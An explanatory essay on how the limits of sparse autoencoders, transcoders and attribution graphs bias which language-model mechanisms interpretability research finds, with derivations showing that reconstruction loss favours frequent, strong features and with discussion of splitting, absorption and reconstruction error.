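# How the limits of interpretability tools bias which mechanisms are found

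## What do interpretability tools measure, and what does their fidelity mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The developers of a large language model design a training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. They don't write the procedures that the model ends up using, and are as unfamiliar with them as anyone else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of recovering those procedures as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them.

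The first of these steps depends on tools, and the most popular tools reconstruct only part of what a network computes. If the part they leave out differs in kind from the part they reconstruct, the published mechanisms are a skewed sample of those in the network.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, the list has 2,304 entries. Two kinds of component change the activations from layer to layer. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at a single token. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

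Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time often fails. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and visualisations of the neuron revealed no property that all three share. The paper proposes a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents internally. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit, or mechanism, is a set of features or components, together with the causal links between them, that produces some behaviour.

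Why would one neuron serve several unrelated features? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the explanation that most later work takes for granted. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store $m$ features in $n$ dimensions with $m$ much larger than $n$:

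$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference is low when features are sparse, because most of the $a_j$ are then zero on any given token and collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks trained on artificial data, but said they did not know how far it carried over to real ones. They also found no satisfactory definition of "feature" and worked with three candidates. So there is no agreed list of a language model's features to check a tool against, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a field that relies on proxy measures instead.

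### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used for their public collection of more than 400 SAEs, it has two steps:

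$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a score for each of many thousands of learned units, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. Some versions zero everything below a threshold, while the TopK version keeps only the $K$ largest scores. Each unit also has a direction of its own, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the surviving scores. The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

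$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{z})$$

where $S$ penalises activity, either by counting the active units or by summing their magnitudes, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units latents, to keep them apart from the features that the network itself is supposed to contain. The distinction matters a good deal, because no term in the loss rewards a match between the two. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, accordingly treat recovery of the underlying structure as a separate result from good reconstruction, one that needs its own evidence.

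An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder replaces a step of computation between two points. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the first term of the loss becomes $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders because the effect of an earlier latent on a later one through an MLP's many neurons changes with every input. An earlier transcoder latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for all inputs. A transcoder's reconstruction error is the part of the MLP's computation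 that it fails to reproduce.

An attribution graph combines such parts into a proposed mechanism for one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built these graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add back its reconstruction errors so that the final output exactly matches the model's, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent the reconstruction errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. Pruning then cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour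 explained by about 20%.

### Three measures of fidelity

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) adds up the squared reconstruction error over a large set of tokens $t$ and divides it by the squared error of always guessing the average activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0.10 means that 90% of variance is explained. L0, the average number of latents active on a token, measures sparsity. A fidelity figure means little without it, since almost any tool reconstructs better when it can use more latents. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88 for their largest transcoder on a small 18-layer model, and 21.7% at an L0 of 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

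The third measure is how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace the true activation with the reconstruction. It shows whether the part missing from the reconstruction affected the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-latent SAE inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The raw rise is easier to interpret than "loss recovered", a popular rescaling that gives 100% to a perfect reconstruction and 0% to replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), one SAE on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 19 scores 92.2% on loss recovered while raising the loss by 0.579, which multiplies the model's effective number of equally likely next tokens by about 1.8.

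SAEs with similar FVU can also raise the loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but a consistently larger rise in loss for the residual stream. They suspect this is because every later component takes its input from it.

A high figure for variance explained may reflect only how well an SAE reconstructs a single direction. In some models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values, so one direction holds nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

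### Why 90% of the variance is not 90% of the mechanisms

Suppose a layer has 100 independent features in perpendicular directions, and a total variance of 100 units. Ten of the features contribute 9 units each, and the other ninety share the remaining 10 units, about 0.11 each. An SAE that reconstructs the first ten perfectly and ignores the rest has an FVU of 0.10, meaning it explains 90% of the variance, even though it captures only 10% of the features.

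The figure may be even lower for mechanisms, because the SAE has to capture all of a mechanism's parts. If each mechanism links two features and every pair is equally likely, the SAE captures both features in 45 of 4,950 pairs, or 0.9%. Real networks surely don't pair features at random, so this isn't an estimate, but it shows how much lower the share of mechanisms captured can be than the share of features.

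A second SAE could find all 100 features but underestimate each one's departure from its average by 32%. Its squared error would be $0.32^2$, or about 0.10 of the variance, so it would have the same FVU as the first SAE despite missing no features.

A feature can account for a small share of the variance and still be strong when it is active. If a feature is active with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. Strength 6 on half of all tokens gives a variance of 9. Strength 10.5 on one token in a thousand gives about 0.11, even though that feature is much stronger when active.

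Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment this arithmetic suggests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations of 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were far more frequent than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. The directions were random and the features independent, which is unlikely to be true of a language model, so these recovery rates should not be applied to one. But the results still show that a fidelity score cannot be converted into a recovery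 rate without knowing a lot about the features in advance.

### How a mechanism gets into the literature

The question is whether the mechanisms researchers have found with these tools are a skewed sample of those that networks use, with too many that are easy to measure and too few that are important. Importance here means how much a specified behaviour changes when someone alters the feature or mechanism, so a mechanism can be important for one behaviour and irrelevant to another.

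Four things have to happen before a mechanism $m$ appears in print. The network must represent it in a form that the tool can capture, the tool must detect it, a researcher must interpret it, and someone must report it. The chance of all four is a product:

$$P(\text{in print} \mid m) = P(\text{capturable}) \times P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{interpreted}) \times P(\text{reported})$$

with each factor conditional on the ones before it. Astronomers call a probability of this kind, as it varies with the properties of the object, a selection function. Modest preferences compound. A kind of mechanism that passes each step 90% of the time gets into print 66% of the time, and a kind that passes each step 60% of the time gets there 13% of the time, a fivefold difference.

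SAEs assume that a feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes exceptions, such as the vectors GPT-2 uses for a token's position, which form a helix. Attribution graphs have a different limitation, because they take attention patterns as given and don't explain how the model computes them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for the correct option but didn't show how the model had picked 1945.

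**Detection.** A dictionary may lack a latent for a feature it could capture, because it is too small or was trained on too narrow a range of text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. Ameisen and colleagues examined a model's refusal of a scrambled request for malware. Their graph had almost nothing but error nodes over the scrambled words, and they could not trace where the refusal came from.

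**Interpretation.** Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Of those 38, 16 seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, which hints that simple latents are more likely to be judged interpretable, though the sample is small. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked theirs on arithmetic problems, where they could map a latent's behaviour completely, and found that they had mislabelled several latents. They had labelled one as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

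Researchers choose which prompts to study and which graphs to show. Ameisen and colleagues say that they focused on cases where attention was not central to the computation, and that their simplified diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. These choices are sensible for explaining a new method, but they make the published cases a poor guide to how often the method works.

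### Three claims that are easy to run together

Criticism of these tools tends to conflate three claims: that they miss things, that they miss some kinds of thing more than others, and that the kinds they miss matter more. The fidelity figures above all show that the first claim is true, but it does not imply the second. If a tool missed nine in ten mechanisms at random, the ones it found would be a small but representative sample, and it would be safe to generalise from them.

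Showing that a tool detects features unevenly requires comparing its detection rates across kinds of features. Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison on artificial data, where almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. The comparison is harder for a real language model because nobody has a full list of its features.

Only the third claim has practical consequences, and it does not follow from the second either. A forest survey that misses seedlings will badly undercount the trees but still estimate the amount of timber almost correctly. *Representation biases* (2025) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that give strong signals and neglects others that may matter as much. But the paper also acknowledges that the easily found features play an important causal role in behaviour. If so, the sample could be skewed and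 still contain most of what matters.

Settling this requires a measure of importance that does not depend on the tool being tested. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) computed the average difference in activation between prompts for translation into English and prompts for translation into other languages in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When they added this "English direction" at a single token position in the second group of prompts, 76–97% of the outputs were in English at the layer where the switch set in. They then tried to produce the same switch with hand-checked latents from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), using SAEs whose reconstruction error was only 4–10% of the activation's length. The share of English outputs stayed at its ordinary level of 0–5%. Even the 50 best latents together spanned only about half of the English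 direction at the layers where it took effect, compared with 80% a few layers earlier. Qian and Scherrer note that another dictionary, or another way of choosing latents, might succeed. But the direction clearly affected the output language, and the SAEs' good reconstruction scores did not reveal that the latents would fail to reproduce its effect.

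## Why does training for reconstruction favour common and strong features?

The SAE loss has two terms, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, and neither depends on how a feature affects the model's output. Because a dictionary has a limited number of latents, some features don't get a latent, and the loss determines which. A short calculation shows that the loss favours common, strong features.

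### How much one latent is worth

Take a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $m$, and whose direction is perpendicular to those of all other features. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction misses by $m$ on each of those tokens, which adds $pm^2$ to the average squared error. (The decoder's constant term can lower this to $p(1-p)m^2$, which is almost the same for a rare feature.)

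Now give the feature a latent of its own, with a decoder direction of length one. When the feature is active, the latent takes some value $z$, and an L1 penalty, which charges in proportion to total activity, adds $\lambda z$. The loss on such a token is

$$(m-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

This is lowest at $z = m - \lambda/2$, as long as $m$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and its value there is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent the loss was $m^2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent therefore saves

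$$G = p\left(m^2 - \lambda m + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If $m$ is at or below $\lambda/2$, the best value of $z$ is zero and the latent saves nothing. An SAE with room for $N$ latents reaches its lowest loss by representing the $N$ features with the largest $G$. With $\lambda = 1$, three features compare as follows:

| Feature | $p$ | $m$ | Saving per active token | Average saving $G$ |
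|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly common, moderate | 0.01 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.0225 |
| Very rare, strong | 0.000001 | 10 | 90.25 | 0.00009 |
| Common, weak | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

On a token where the very rare feature appears, its latent reduces the loss 40 times as much as the moderate feature's latent does on a token where that feature appears. But the very rare feature appears 10,000 times less often, so its latent reduces the loss about 250 times less overall. It would need a strength of about 150 to match the moderate one. The weak feature gets no latent, however many spare ones the dictionary has.

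The penalty also makes each activation too low by $\lambda/2$ for the features that do get latents. In the example, this is 5% of the true strength for the strong feature and 25% for the moderate one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer SAE designs that reduce this shrinkage by deciding whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. These designs still favour common features. With a penalty that counts active latents, for example, the saving is $p(m^2-\lambda)$, which is still proportional to $p$. TopK has no penalty, but it reconstructs a weak feature on a token only if the feature's activation is among the $K$ largest.

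Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) published a closely related derivation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents that feature $i$ receives and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when the feature is active. If every feature has strength one, a latent for feature $i$ lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so widening the SAE adds features in decreasing order of frequency.

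The same reasoning applies to transcoders, where $m$ is the strength of the feature's contribution to the MLP's output. This measure is a little closer to what the network does, but a small contribution can still determine the final answer.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real features overlap. If a feature's direction lies partly along directions that the SAE already reconstructs, a dedicated latent saves less than $G$. Features also occur together in patterns, which causes the splitting, absorption and mixing described below. Their strength varies from token to token, so the saving is an average over many values of $m$.

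The calculation also assumes that a feature needs only one latent. Some features have several dimensions, such as the helix that GPT-2 uses for token positions, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering such a shape with more latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most frequent feature behaved like this. An SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because it used most of its latents on that one feature.

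They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the benefit levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They then looked for tightly packed latents in a few Gemma Scope SAEs and found between 10 and 100 near-duplicates in some of them. In the SAE they examined closely, each of these had a nearest neighbour that never activated. Heavy crowding therefore looks unlikely in the SAEs they checked, but wherever it occurred, it would worsen the shortage of latents for rare features.

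Finally, $G$ describes the best possible SAE, and training may end far from it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that rarity also slows learning. Training corrects a latent's direction by an average over all tokens, so the correction from a feature active on a fraction $p$ of them is proportional to $p$. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common of $K$ features is proportional to $1/i$, plain gradient descent takes at least $K$ times as long to fix the slowest direction as the fastest. Under simplifying assumptions, Adam, an optimiser that many SAE developers use, lowers this minimum ratio to $\sqrt{K}$, which is 128 for 16,384 features. Vafaii and colleagues propose a training method that compensates for rarity.

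Learning a rare feature reduces the loss less than learning a common one, and it takes longer. A wider dictionary helps with the first problem but not the second. The 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million appears 4,000 times in training, and a feature active on one in a billion appears four times.

The preference for strength can also be extreme. In models where one direction holds nearly all the variance, Delisle and Tan found that each training run rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents. They ranked latents by how much damage removing each one did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a match. In these models, the latents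 that looked most important were largely a product of one very strong direction and the random start of training.

### Concept coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best evidence that frequency decides what an SAE finds in a large language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest SAE with about 12 million live latents.

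To test whether an SAE had a latent for some concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

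They applied this test to chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express and whose frequencies varied widely. Elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely had none. Concepts became more likely than not to have a latent at a similar frequency in all four categories. This threshold was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is a little under one in 12 million for the largest SAE.

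When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. They resembled a sigmoid in the logarithm of frequency, rising from almost no coverage to almost full coverage. The calculation above would give a sharp step if all concepts had the same strength. Differences in strength and errors by the raters would both smooth that step into a gradual rise.

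If concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, we would expect the threshold to be inversely proportional to the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection but call it speculative. Zipf's law doesn't explain why the constant is so close to one, which may be partly a coincidence. Templeton and colleagues counted how often a word appeared, but a latent for a country, for example, often also responds to descriptions of the country. Their count also included other senses of words such as "lead".

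If the relationship continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. Adding latents is an inefficient way to reach that number, since increasing the total about eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million, multiplied the live latents by only about 4.4. Templeton and colleagues also expect the training data required to grow in proportion to the number of features, if each feature needs a fixed number of examples.

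If a concept is rare in the training data, the model itself might have no feature for it, in which case the SAE has missed nothing. The SAEs were trained on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so the study can't distinguish features the model lacks from features the SAEs missed. London's boroughs provide a partial check. Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many, so it clearly had information about them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE.

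Some of the missing boroughs may be present in the reconstruction as combinations of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can jointly specify a concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. The coverage curve measures how often a concept has its own latent, so the share of concepts the SAE represents in some form could be considerably higher. But a concept that exists only as a combination is easy to miss for someone searching a list of labelled latents.

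### Evidence from other models

No one seems to have directly replicated this count on another language model. The closest result is from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Position* whether SAEs that start from different random weights learn the same latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and paired latents from separate runs by the similarity of their decoder directions, where 1 means identical.

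| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The less often a latent activates, the more its direction depends on the random start. This fits the idea that training has too few examples to settle rare latents, but it doesn't measure coverage, because the table omits features that neither run learned. On artificial data with ten times as many features as latents, Song and colleagues also found that the number of latents a group of features received grew as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another would get about 25 times as many latents.

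*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar case in images. It compares the latents of image SAEs with human labels for photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, which the paper attributes to how few such birds the dataset contains. This is only one example, but the frequency effect does not appear to be limited to Claude or to text.

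### Feature splitting

As well as adding rarer features, a wider dictionary spreads some concepts that have a single latent in a smaller SAE over several latents, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, with each latent in the larger SAEs representing something more specific.

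The formula for $G$ suggests why this happens. Suppose the fairly common feature from the table has a variant that makes up a tenth of its occurrences and differs from the usual case by a strength of 2 in some new direction. A latent for the variant saves $0.001 \times 1.5^2 = 0.00225$, which is 25 times as much as a latent for the very rare, strong feature, so the variant gets a latent first.

Splitting therefore inflates the apparent share of common topics. In a count of latents by subject, San Francisco would have eleven in the largest SAE, while many of London's boroughs would have none. Splitting also affects experiments, because switching off one of the eleven latents may have little effect even if the model relies heavily on the concept.

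Splitting is not always harmful. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l", and noted that both were still easy to identify. Not all the extra latents in larger SAEs subdivide old concepts, either. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs that had no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest.

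### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as their test case. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to read the first letter from the model's activations. The probe gave them a reference direction for each letter without using an SAE.

One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE looked like a detector for words that start with "S". It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a "starts with S" probe classified it correctly. Instead, a latent for "short" and its variants activated. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

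Chanin and colleagues then switched off latents one at a time and measured how much the model still preferred the correct letter. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent along the probe direction before switching the latent off, which showed that the "short" latent had absorbed the general feature.

The sparsity penalty favours using one latent for features that occur together. Whenever the word "short" appears, for example, the features for "short" and for words starting with "S" are both present. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, representing them with two latents takes a total activity of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the directions gives the same reconstruction with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Each time the word appears, using the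 single latent lowers an L1 penalty by $0.59\lambda$ and a penalty that counts active latents by $\lambda$.

In a test with four artificial features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

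This biases researchers towards finding specific mechanisms over general ones. When the model gives the first letter of "short", its output depends on a direction that "short" shares with other words starting with "S". Someone tracing the output would see a latent for "short" alone and might conclude that the model has memorised the answer. The general latent still looks reliable because the examples that activate it all start with "S", and researchers labelling latents usually look at those examples and not at the ones where it should have been active.

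Absorption does not seem to affect rare features more than common ones. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compares the absorption rate of the 26 letters with how often each occurs. The rate was below 0.1 for Q, J and X, and common letters tended to have slightly higher rates (a rank correlation of 0.40). This evidence is weak because it comes from 26 data points and an SAE whose training included a term designed to reduce absorption. But the correlation fits the mechanism, because a common letter begins more words that could absorb it. A common feature can therefore have its own latent and still be poorly represented.

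### The wrong sparsity level

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents, has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low corrupts the latents. Developers often treat L0 as a matter of preference, with lower values giving simpler explanations but somewhat less accuracy.

To see why, imagine that feature A is active, that feature B accompanies it with probability $q$, and that the SAE may use only one latent. Both features have strength 1. If the latent for A points purely along A, the expected squared error is $q$, because the reconstruction misses B whenever B is present. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of B's direction to the latent changes the error to

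$$q(1-\varepsilon)^2 + (1-q)\varepsilon^2$$

which is lowest at $\varepsilon = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.6$ the error falls from 0.6 to 0.24, so the loss rewards a latent that mixes the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 is too low, a trained SAE can reconstruct its inputs better than one with the correct features. They used an artificial dataset of 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time. They trained one SAE with an L0 of 5 and built another by hand from the true feature directions, restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training that starts from it moves away from it.

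The error affected every latent in the SAE whose L0 was too low, and it was worst in latents for the most frequent features. Features that tend not to occur together also mix into one another's latents with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. When L0 was too high, the SAE still learned many correct latents, though not all. But the damage at high L0 can be large in other settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which the share of features that TopK recovered fell from 98.4% at $K = 20$ to 23.4% at $K = 50$.

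Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, the estimate matched the L0 at which a few latents were best at detecting known concepts. By this measure, most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, as is usual, would then favour those that mix features over one that had found the right directions.

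### When can an SAE recover the true features?

Dictionary learning, an older mathematical field, provides conditions that guarantee recovery of the true features. Song and colleagues build on a result that uses the *spark condition*. A dictionary meets this condition at sparsity $k$ if two different combinations of at most $k$ features never produce the same activation. If the true dictionary and a learned one both meet it, both reproduce the data exactly with at most $k$ active features per example, and the data cover enough combinations of features, then the two dictionaries are the same except for the order and scaling of their directions.

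The theorem guarantees that some set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples is sufficient for a dictionary of $d$ features with $k$ active at a time. For $d = 16$ and $k = 3$, this is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on only 50,000 examples of that kind and still obtained directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, so fewer examples can be enough in practice. But for 16,384 features with 50 active at a time, the number exceeds $10^{290}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

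SAEs for language models also fail the other requirements. They leave a substantial reconstruction error and probably have fewer latents than there are features, and the number of active features surely varies between tokens. The theory also assumes that activations are an exact linear function of the features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when it derives a classic recovery result from a more general theorem. Korznikov and colleagues found low recovery rates on artificial data even with the right size and sparsity, so getting these right is not sufficient.

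Even a correct dictionary would not be enough, because the encoder still has to work out which features are present. Most SAEs compute each latent's activity from a single weighted sum of the input, though in TopK SAEs, whether a latent is active also depends on the scores of all the others. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when two feature directions partly overlap, no function of one such sum can give, for every input, the exact probability that a feature is present. The dictionary may still be the larger problem. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which applying a better inference method to an SAE's learned dictionary did not close the gap in recovery.

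Methods that rely on reconstruction cannot separate two features that always occur together in the same proportion. One latent along their sum reproduces both perfectly, and separate latents would only add to the sparsity penalty. More latents or more of the same text would not help. Separating the features would require training data in which one occurs without the other.

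## What is in the part that the tools fail to reconstruct?

Researchers can compute an SAE's reconstruction error exactly, because they have both the true activation and the SAE's version of it for every token. They can then study the error itself. If it looked like random noise, that would suggest the SAE had missed nothing in particular, but any structure in it gives some idea of what the SAE left out.

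*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the most detailed study of this kind. Earlier work had found that as SAEs get wider, their error falls towards a constant above zero, so adding latents might never remove all of it. Engels and colleagues studied what would remain, using 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

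### Predicting the error from the activation

The error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. The simplest test is to fit a linear probe, a single vector $\mathbf{a}$ such that $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{x}$ predicts the error's squared length, $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. Engels and colleagues report that such probes explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in this squared length. The figure was lower in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. Outside the earliest layers, predictions based on the current token or the size of the activation were much worse.

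Missing features would produce this result. Suppose feature directions are perpendicular, feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when active, and the SAE lacks latents for a set $M$ of features. The error on a token is then the sum of the missing features active there, and its squared length is the sum of their $s_i^2$. Choosing $\mathbf{a} = \sum_{i \in M} s_i\mathbf{f}_i$ predicts this squared length exactly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would be good but imperfect.

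In a harder test, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the whole error vector by fitting a matrix $B$ so that $B\mathbf{x}$ came as close as possible to $\mathbf{e}$. This explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, with lower figures for wider and less sparse SAEs. $B$ did more than correct for the length of Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% too short. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and $\mathbf{x}$ was about 0.5, and it would have been near 1 if $B$ had corrected only for length.

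The matrix splits the error into a linear part, $B\mathbf{x}$, and a nonlinear part, $\mathbf{e} - B\mathbf{x}$. The nonlinear part has its own share of the activation's variance:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{e}_t - B\mathbf{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}$$

For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and $B$ predicts half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.10.

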